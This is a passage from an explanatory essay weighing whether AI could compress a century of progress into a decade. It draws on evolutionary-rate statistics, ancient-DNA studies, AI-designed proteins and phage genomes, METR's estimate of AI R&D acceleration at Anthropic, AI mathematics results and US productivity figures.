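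Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck would be enough to stop an intelligence explosion. The worked example supports a weaker conclusion, because one fixed step still allows the project to speed up tenfold. His case is stronger where many physical processes have to speed up together. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes chips harder to cool. These limits are a serious problem for an explosion over days or weeks, but they matter less for a century of progress in a decade, which requires productivity to rise only about 3.5-fold.

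He adds that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Ord's point that Elo ratings are logarithmic weakens the chess example but not the weather one. A farmer benefits from the accuracy of the forecast, and choosing a scale that makes the improvement look larger doesn't change that benefit.

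### The speed of people and organisations

Even a finished invention changes little until people use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capabilities. They hold this view even though they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

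Their main example is medicine. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues think most discussions end there too soon, and want to know whether regulators could change the process or computer simulations could replace some of the testing. The answer will differ from one delay to another. In 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A government can shorten a notice period, but it can't make a side effect that takes five years to develop appear sooner.

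MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people and institutions would struggle to keep up. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. But they expect technology to advance faster than institutions can adapt, whereas Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to hold back its effects. Competition could favour the faster outcome. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if one country waived its planning rules and its industry doubled every few years, others would feel strong pressure to follow. But resistance can last, and Kapoor and colleagues point to the opposition to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

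They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by leading AI agents. If the gap persists, AI might speed up programming and mathematics much more than fields where it takes years to find out whether an idea was good.

### Which disagreements could be measured?

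A funder could measure how much additional thinking speeds up research by giving some laboratories many more AI researchers but no extra equipment, then comparing their results with those of similar laboratories. That would help to show whether σ for research is closer to 0.3 or to 1. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) modelled 65 US industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Slow industries held back growth only slightly in the model if customers readily switched between the products of different industries, or if workers and capital could move freely. Economists can use existing data to estimate how readily customers switch and how freely workers and capital move.

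Project records could show how much time goes into waiting for tests, deliveries and approvals, and whether those waits get shorter as AI spreads. How fast industry can expand depends on how long a group of factories takes to build another group like itself, including the chips and machine tools. Nobody has built a group of factories that can do this, but engineers could measure how much of its own equipment an automated factory can make, and how quickly.

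The range of work that AI can do is also an empirical question, and different assumptions about it explain much of the disagreement over growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest growth forecasts assume AGI, while the lowest consider only the abilities of models such as GPT-4.

Other disagreements depend on values and choices. MacAskill and Moorhouse would count a century of progress even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced far enough, but someone waiting for a cure might not. Measurement also can't determine how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster drug trials. Some work may always need people because customers want a person to do it. Jones and Tonetti give professional sport as one example of a job that people will probably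 keep for decades, although machines have long been faster than the athletes.

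## Has biological evolution been speeding up, and could AI speed it up?

Kurzweil's series switches from biology to technology partway through, so it can't show whether biological evolution itself has sped up. Biologists have thousands of measurements of evolutionary rates. Rates measured over recent decades are far higher than those measured over millions of years, but most of this apparent acceleration comes from the difference in interval length.

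### Why short intervals look fast

Biologists have two classic units for how fast a trait such as body size evolves. The darwin measures proportional change per million years. To calculate it, they take the natural logarithm of the trait's average size at two dates and divide the difference by the time between them. If a mammal's teeth lengthen from 10 to 10.5 millimetres, the rate is 49 darwins if the change takes 1,000 years and 0.049 darwins if it takes a million. The haldane measures change per generation, in standard deviations of the trait within the population.

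In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compiled rates of evolution from laboratory experiments and the fossil record, over intervals spanning seven orders of magnitude. The shortest intervals gave the highest rates. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern in rates of DNA change and in the rate at which new species form.

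This pattern can appear even if evolution never speeds up. Suppose a snail species' average shell length fluctuates around a fixed value and typically differs by 1% between any two dates, however far apart they are. The table compares this species with two others. In the second, length follows a random walk, with each century's change as likely to be up as down, so the typical total change grows with the square root of time. In the third, length increases steadily. All three change by 1% in the first century.

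| Time between measurements | Fluctuation | Random walk | Steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1%, or 100 darwins | 1%, or 100 darwins | 1%, or 100 darwins |
| 10,000 years | 1%, or 1 darwin | 10%, or 10 darwins | 2.7-fold, or 100 darwins |
| 1 million years | 1%, or 0.01 darwins | 2.7-fold, or 1 darwin | 10⁴³-fold, or 100 darwins |

The calculated rate of evolution for the fluctuating snail falls 10,000-fold as the interval lengthens, even though the snail evolves at a constant pace and in no particular direction. Only a steady trend gives the same rate over every interval, and no real animal could sustain one for a million years.

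According to *Three modes of evolution?* (2024), changes in the shape and size of fossils are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand, and they grow like a random walk only on longer timescales. Many biologists now measure the variance of change per unit of time, which is constant for a random walk. But *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* points out that conventional rates are meaningless wherever the amount of change doesn't depend on the time span.

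Harmon and colleagues rejected a real acceleration of evolution towards the present as the cause of the pattern, mainly because fossils show it too. Two fossils separated by a short interval millions of years ago also give a high rate, so the high rate comes from the interval's length rather than its date. They also saw no reason why evolution should speed up in every group and every place at once. Their argument doesn't rule out an acceleration, but it removes what looked like the best evidence for one.

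Measurement error has the same effect as real fluctuation. If the snail's shell never changed at all, but two samples of shells happened to differ by 1%, a biologist would still calculate a rate of 100 darwins over a century. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, argue that this explains most of the pattern. They fitted five collections of data, on DNA, body size, speciation and extinction, with the formula

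rate = h/t + mt + b

where t is the length of the interval. The first term represents errors of constant size divided by time, and the other two represent a true rate that is constant or changes steadily with the interval. The first term dominated at short intervals in all five collections.

They then randomly shuffled which change went with which interval, so a change measured over a century might be divided by ten million years. In the largest collection, with 5,886 rates, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation, while curves fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. The real pairing of changes and intervals therefore added almost nothing to the fit. However, shuffling can't distinguish measurement error from real back-and-forth fluctuation, because both make the amount of change independent of the interval. So O'Meara and Beaulieu have a stronger case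 that the pattern is an artefact of dividing by time than that it comes from error. The artefact is a hyperbola that, like the one in the milestone lists, can arise without any acceleration.

A fairer test applies one method to a long stretch of history. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* estimates how fast the bodies of early animals evolved, using three timescales for their origin. On all three, the rate peaked near the start of the Cambrian period, about 540 million years ago, and then fell steeply, which doesn't fit a steady acceleration.

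Generation time is also evidence against a speed-up. *Estimates of the Mutation Rate per Year* (Lewin and Eyre-Walker, 2025) compared 133 species of animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and found that species with longer generations had fewer mutations per year. Our own ancestors went from single cells that could divide within days or hours to apes that take more than a decade to mature. If the same relationship held in the past, the yearly supply of mutations in each genome probably fell along the line of descent that the milestone lists follow.

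### Did human evolution accelerate?

The strongest case for a real acceleration comes from our own species over the past few tens of thousands of years. The anthropologist John Hawks and his co-authors made this case in 2007. As Hawks recounts in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, they searched the DNA of living people of European, African and East Asian ancestry for variants that had arisen within the past 40,000 years and spread quickly. Such a variant carries a long stretch of neighbouring DNA with it, because too few generations have passed to break the stretch up. They found hundreds of apparent examples and estimated that selection had affected about one gene in seven.

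This implied a rate of adaptive change about ten times the long-term average. If selection had been this common for 100,000 years, hundreds of new variants should have spread to everybody, leaving wide regions of the genome with almost no variation. Geneticists knew that such regions were very rare, so Hawks and his co-authors concluded that adaptive change had sped up.

They proposed two causes. Farming and earlier migrations into new climates exposed people to new foods, diseases and conditions. The human population also grew more than a hundredfold. Helpful mutations are extremely rare and each birth is another chance of one, so Hawks compares this growth to buying a hundred times as many lottery tickets. This second cause is a genetic counterpart to Kremer's argument that more people have more ideas, and it doesn't depend on anyone becoming more intelligent.

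DNA from living people is an indirect record of past evolution because it contains only the variants that survived. Ancient DNA lets researchers track how common variants were at different times. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 6,438 modern people and 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years. Of the ancient people, 10,016 were new to the record. David Reich's laboratory at Harvard led the work.

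The main difficulty is migration. If farmers who carry a variant replace hunters who lack it, the variant becomes common even if it is useless. Akbari and colleagues therefore used each person's genetic similarity to everyone else to predict which variants that person carried. They tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. If a variant's frequency keeps rising or falling by more than ancestry can explain, the variant is probably under selection.

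They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%. Earlier studies of this kind had found at most 21. Using a looser threshold, at which half of the signals would be false, they estimated at least 3,800 real ones. Selection was typically weak, with a median advantage or disadvantage of 0.86% per generation, but some was much stronger. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost none to about 20% of gene copies in 4,000 years, perhaps because it protected against some infection.

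Even so, directional selection accounted for only about 2% of the change in variant frequencies. The rest came from chance, migration and selection that kept changing direction, so rapid genetic change does not necessarily mean rapid adaptation.

Hawks interprets these results as confirming the acceleration he proposed, and the Broad Institute takes the same view in the title of *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*. Akbari and colleagues are more careful. They point out that if selection had been this common and steady for tens of thousands of years, populations in different parts of the world should differ completely at many places in the genome, but such differences are rare. One explanation is that selection has recently become more intense. The explanation they call simplest is that selection on a given variant often weakens or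 reverses before everybody carries it.

Their data include clear reversals. A variant of the gene TYK2 that makes people vulnerable to tuberculosis rose from almost zero to 9% between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%. Over the whole 9,000 years it gained about a third of a percentage point per thousand years. Over the last 3,000 it lost two points per thousand years, six times as fast. The same effect appeared in the fluctuating snail, and could account for part of the tenfold acceleration that Hawks and his co-authors calculated. Variants that rise for a few thousand years and then disappear count towards the recent rate but not the long-term one.

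Comparing periods within the ancient DNA mostly avoids this problem, and here Akbari and colleagues did find an increase. Selection on variants that affect immunity, blood and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age than in the Mesolithic and Neolithic periods before it. They suggest new diets, larger populations and living closer to animals as causes. The evidence for a further increase after the Bronze Age is much weaker. Some trends even stopped. Variants that are associated today with more years of schooling became more common until about 2,000 years ago, and then the trend faded. In Iceland it ran the other way during the past century. (Schooling didn't exist for most of that time, so nobody knows which trait selection was favouring.)

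Human adaptation probably sped up after people began to farm, but it is unclear by how much, and there is no sign that it has kept accelerating since. The best ancient-DNA evidence also comes from one part of the world. The same team has found 40 variants under selection in about 1,800 genomes from East Asia, but DNA survives poorly in the climate of Africa, where the 2007 work suggested that strong selection began earlier.

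### What AI could speed up, and what it would have to wait for

AI could help people change living things on purpose, whereas farming changed human evolution by accident. Each way of using AI to do this has its own slowest step, which limits how fast the change can happen.

| Use of AI | What it could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules and genomes | Finding a sequence worth making | Making the DNA, growing it in cells and testing the result |
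| Guiding selection in the laboratory | Choosing which variants to test and keep | Growing each new round |
| Editing or selecting in populations | Choosing the genetic change | Safety trials, approval and the organism's generation time |

Design has advanced furthest, and it has produced the most quoted claim about AI and the speed of evolution. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes an AI model trained on billions of natural proteins. The company, founded by former Meta scientists, hid parts of each protein's sequence, structure and function during training, and the model learned to fill them in. The company then used the model to design a green fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow, and said this was equivalent to "over 500 million years" of evolution.

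The researchers gave the model the structure of a few building blocks at the core of a natural fluorescent protein, and it proposed complete proteins around them. They made and tested 96. Several glowed, including one that was very unlike any known protein. That one was 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins and took a week to develop its glow, while natural ones take less than a day. In a second round, the model proposed more designs starting from the dim protein, and the researchers tested another 96. The best of these, esmGFP, is about as bright as natural fluorescent proteins and matches the closest known natural one at 58% of its 229 positions.

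The figure of 500 million years is based on those 96 differences. EvolutionaryScale used the rate at which natural fluorescent proteins have diverged to estimate how long evolution would have taken to produce that many differences. Natural fluorescent proteins that differ by a similar amount come from lineages that separated hundreds of millions of years ago.

But that is how long two lineages took to drift apart when nothing required them to, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to make a fluorescent protein with 96 differences. Similarly, scribes copying a poem by hand may gradually change four words in ten over a thousand years, but someone who makes as many changes in an afternoon hasn't done a thousand years of work. Many of the 96 changes may also not affect what the protein does, since it glows green about as brightly as before.

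The comparison also leaves out that ESM3 was trained on billions of proteins that evolution had already tested, and that it started from the working core of one of them. If the two rounds of laboratory work had taken a whole year, the claim would imply a speed-up of 500 million times, and nobody's protein research goes that much faster with ESM3. A useful measure would be how long researchers take, and how many proteins they have to make, to get one with a given function with and without the model. On that measure ESM3 still looks impressive, because 192 proteins is a small number to test for such an unusual result.

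A protein that works in a test may fail in an organism. In Live Science's *'ChatGPT moment for biology'*, Tiffany Taylor, a professor at the University of Bath, welcomed the model but said scientists still lack a basic understanding of how new proteins behave inside a living system.

Genome designers face that problem directly, because the parts of a genome must work together. In 2025 King, Driscoll and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first AI-designed genomes that produced working viruses. For *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, they used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on ΦX174, a virus with 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Of the 302 designs they chose to make, 16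 produced viable viruses. Several of these outgrew ΦX174 in competition, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174.

About one design in 19 worked, which is a practical success rate when testing only requires mixing DNA with bacteria and seeing whether they die. The odds could be much worse for larger genomes. If a genome needed two sections of this size, and each independently had the same chance of working, only about one design in 350 would succeed. Better models would improve those odds, but the human genome is about 600,000 times as long as that of ΦX174. Laboratories would also have to wait for any organism larger than a microbe to grow before they could see what its genome does.

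### Rounds and generations

In laboratory selection, researchers make many variants of a gene or organism, keep the best and vary those again. AI can reduce the number of rounds by choosing better variants. EvolutionaryScale mentions that Hie and colleagues used earlier models from the same series to improve antibodies this way. But AI can't make cells divide faster. Suppose a project needs ten two-week rounds, and a good model cuts that to two rounds. The project then takes four weeks instead of 20. A model a thousand times faster would save almost no more time, because growth and testing take up nearly all of the remaining four weeks.

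Dairy cattle breeding has already shown that better prediction can speed up change in whole animals, but only so far. Breeders used to wait until a bull's daughters produced milk before deciding whether to breed from him widely. Since about 2009 they have been able to judge him from his DNA as a calf, which takes several years off each generation, though he still has to grow up before he can breed.

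Generation time matters even more when a change has to spread through a wild or human population. Each generation, selection multiplies the ratio of copies with a variant to copies without it by about 1 + s, where s is the variant's advantage. For the variant to go from 1% to 50%, that ratio has to rise 99-fold. This takes about 537 generations with the median advantage that Akbari and colleagues found, and about 107 with the 4.4% advantage of the coeliac variant.

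A gene drive, a piece of engineered DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, is much faster. Nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it, instead of half. If the drive copies itself perfectly and does no harm, and the animals mate at random, the share of gene copies without it is squared each generation. A drive that starts at 1% then passes 50% in the seventh generation. The table shows how long each process would take to go from 1% to at least 50%.

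| Organism | Generation | Gene drive | Strong selection (4.4%) | Median selection (0.86%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 12 days | 12 weeks | 3.5 years | 18 years |
| Mouse | 3 months | 21 months | 27 years | 134 years |
| Person | 28 years | 196 years | 3,000 years | 15,000 years |

People could already change an insect population faster than natural selection normally does, even without AI. AI might design a safer gene drive sooner, but regulators would still want caged trials and then field trials, which run over many insect generations.

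The wait is far longer in people. Most gene therapies alter cells that patients don't pass on to their children. Editing or choosing embryos could change the next generation, but only in the families who used it, and late side effects would take decades to appear in the first children. It might be possible to shorten the wait by growing eggs and sperm from stem cells and running several generations of selection in a dish. Biologists have already grown working eggs from mouse stem cells. If they could do this safely with human cells, each generation of selection might take months instead of decades. But a child would still have to grow up before anyone knew whether the predictions used in the selection had been right.

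### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the best-known forecast for biology as a whole. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that powerful AI would let biologists and doctors make 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to ten years after it arrives. This is roughly a tenfold acceleration, the same as MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade.

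Amodei lists several things that would limit how much intelligence could speed up progress, including the pace at which cells and animals grow, missing data, problems that are too complex or chaotic to predict, and laws and habits. He settled on a tenfold speed-up rather than a thousandfold one because of such limits.

His positive argument is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive much of the progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made them earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but nobody turned it into a gene-editing tool for about 25 years. A large number of capable AI researchers might have noticed the possibility much sooner. The example is plausible but relies on hindsight. In the 1980s CRISPR was one of many unexplained findings, most of which never led to a tool, and AI researchers would have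 had to investigate many of those too. They would have had the capacity to do this on paper, but not always in the laboratory.

Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs don't work very well. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. If AI found much better drugs, trials could be smaller and finish recruiting sooner. The argument works well for a drug that shrinks tumours within weeks, but poorly for one meant to delay dementia by ten years, unless researchers can find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the outcome.

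The main reason for doubt, which Thorstad describes, is that the number of new drugs per dollar of research has fallen steeply since the 1950s. Over the same period biologists gained DNA sequencing, protein databases and fast computers, so better tools and more information have failed to speed up medicine before. Amodei could reply that AI would do the thinking itself, rather than give people more to think about as those tools did. That reply is strongest for the early stages of research, where designs like esmGFP and the 16 viruses came quickly. It is weaker for the later stages, which take most of the time between an idea and a treatment.

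If researchers ran enough trials side by side, a decade could still bring a century's worth of new treatments, but not a century's worth of lessons that have to be learned from patients one after another. Humans would barely evolve in that time, because ten years is about a third of a generation.

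## Is the acceleration visible yet?

If AI speeds up research, the effect should appear first inside AI companies, where the feedback loop is shortest and people adopt new models soonest. METR has found signs of it there. AI has also produced very fast results in mathematics. There is less evidence of acceleration in the rest of science, and US productivity is growing at an ordinary rate.

### Inside the AI companies

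In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, and METR took no payment. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

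The main public evidence for acceleration is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The index is roughly logarithmic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model gains about 4.5 points on the original index each time the computing power used in training or the efficiency of training doubles. A steady rise in points therefore reflects exponential growth in those inputs. If computing power and efficiency together used to grow tenfold a year, doubling the pace on the index would correspond to hundredfold growth a year.

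The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR says the drop may be because earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

The timing of releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company improves its AI steadily but switches from releasing a model every six months to releasing one every month. Its best public model used to be up to six months out of date and is now at most one month out of date, so the switch looks like a burst of progress. When Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, studied whether capabilities had accelerated, it corrected for this by drawing straight lines between record-setting releases. METR's estimate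 uses unreleased models too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. Recent internal models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and make that reading harder to defend. However, one year of faster progress can't show whether the pace will keep rising or has risen once and will stay there.

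METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. But the public can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

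Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. Its safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models may have crossed the threshold.

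On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. In its amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so the statement is partly a forecast. The disagreement over whether Anthropic had already reached a factor of two also matters less than it sounds, because a measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.

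OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November. It estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

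An agent's success rate doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research, because somebody has to check its work and redo the failures. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. With a 23% success rate, the researcher spends an average of 2.8 hours per task, which is only 7% faster than working without the agent. With a 46% success rate, the average is 2.1 hours, which is 42% faster. In this example, doubling the success rate makes the gain in speed six times as large. The gain also depends on which tasks researchers delegate, since they probably keep the ones they expect agents to fail.

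*Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI post from September with the same main title, explains how the company measured success up to July. An AI system judged whether agents had succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and OpenAI left out the unclear cases. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more of them, on average, than at any time since records began in January 2025, though OpenAI also had much more computing power by then. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

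*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that publicly available models are improving quickly too, but their abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Even if AI doubled the pace of progress, the loop might not be self-sustaining, because AI companies are also adding chips and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if those inputs stopped growing. In September 2026 they gave rough numerical estimates for the condition under which it would.

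The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so keeping the pace steady takes 1% more research effort for every 1% gain in efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency also raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If that increase makes research 1% more productive, better models supply the extra effort themselves. For that to happen, one full point must make research about 15% more productive (1% ÷ 0.065). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

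To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded gain of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

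The 9% figure may be too high, for two reasons. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and labour is only one input to research. If experiments needed computing power and labour in equal measure, making staff four times as productive would only double research output, and each point would be worth about 4%.

But 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the return per point appears to be rising. If the gain had reached twofold after 12 points and then doubled over the last four, each of those four points would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold.

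The threshold is just as uncertain. It is correct only if efficiency has grown exactly as fast as research effort, but estimates of the ratio of their growth rates run from about 0.5 to 2.7. At 0.5, each point would need to be worth 31%, and at 2.7, only 6%. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for determining whether the loop has crossed the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment of Anthropic, used METR's result to estimate how much faster researchers are working. Progress in AI comes from better software and more computing power, so if growth in computing power doesn't speed up, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software research needs both people and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, people must work four to nine times as fast.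 Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier ideas get used up sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold from internal models.

The two figures are close, but one depends on several rough assumptions and the other on people's impressions of their own work. Even a tenfold gain wouldn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. Spread over about 16 or 17 points of progress, it would average 15% a point, but Anthropic's newest internal models are probably further than that above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make the average lower.

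### Mathematics, where nothing has to grow or be built

Mathematicians don't need to wait for cells to divide or factories to open, so mathematics shows how fast AI can work when a job is almost entirely thinking. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, which solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

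Together, the agents worked for up to 880,000 hours, or about 100 years without a break. A large team of agents can evidently work on one hard problem without just repeating work, which is relevant to Trammell's question about parallel research. But we can't tell from a single run how much the extra agents helped. A team of 1,000 might have needed 880 hours, or only 100.

Dividing the 26 years since the prize was announced by 88 hours does not measure a speed-up, because few mathematicians worked on the problem continuously and the agents started with everything people had learned in the meantime. How much they started with is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

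A second case allows a better comparison. On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and the agents took 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. In 2012, a team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier finished formalising one part of the classification, the odd order theorem, whose proof was about 255 pages long. That work took six years. At that rate, the whole classification would have taken about 350 years. This exaggerates the difference, because Gonthier's team had to build many of its tools and basic results from scratch, but no reasonable correction would reduce 350 years to anything close to 24 days.

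These cases are strong evidence that AI can make some kinds of difficult thinking hundreds or thousands of times faster, but weak evidence about fields where ideas have to be tested in the physical world. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so agents can make thousands of attempts and discard the failures. A drug designer with thousands of candidates still has to find out which ones work in patients. Software is closer to mathematics, and AI research falls in between, because researchers can test code in seconds but a large training run takes weeks.

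Faster progress in mathematics also doesn't automatically produce faster progress in technology. Engineers were already designing aircraft and pipelines with approximate solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, and a proof that the equations can blow up doesn't directly improve those designs.

### Scientists and the economy

The best recent figures for science as a whole come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. If work that used to fill a 45-hour week now takes 38 hours, it goes about 18% faster. That is a large benefit for a tool that has spread so quickly, but a century of progress in a decade would require research to go ten times as fast.

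About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said theirs had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. This is what we would expect if the weak-links argument is right. But a growing backlog could also mean that AI has made hypotheses easier to generate, and many of them may not be worth testing. The survey also relies on scientists' own estimates, two of the organisations behind it develop AI, and saving time does not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

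In the economy, the clearest acceleration is in the revenue of AI companies. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has been growing tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total, while OpenAI's has been growing three- to fourfold. If one company had 90% of revenue and grew 3.5-fold a year while another had 10% and grew tenfold, their combined revenue would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate had changed.

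US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November (Axios, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). That is fast for a rich country, but it is a single quarter, and part of the growth came from building the infrastructure for AI. Building a data centre adds to output even if the AI it runs never makes anyone more productive.

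Output per hour of work is a better guide to what AI has contributed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that it had risen 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range of annual growth rates over the previous two years. At that rate, productivity doubles in about 33 years. The figure shows no sign of a sharp acceleration, though it can't show what growth would have been without AI.

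### Why fast AI and slow productivity can go together

Arithmetic explains some of the gap. Suppose AI makes 5% of all work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The economy then needs 4.5% less labour for the same output, so productivity rises by 4.7%. If companies take five years to adopt the technology, that adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which then returns to its previous rate. Statisticians would have trouble separating a gain of that size from the ordinary ups and downs of the economy.

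METR dates the doubling at Anthropic from October 2025, and part of its evidence comes from models that only Anthropic could use. Productivity figures for the third quarter of 2026 could hardly reflect much of that progress, so they don't count strongly against the case for acceleration.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what will happen next. The gains may only be delayed. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, after companies had spent years reorganising around computers, but it slowed again about a decade later. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected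 AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year.
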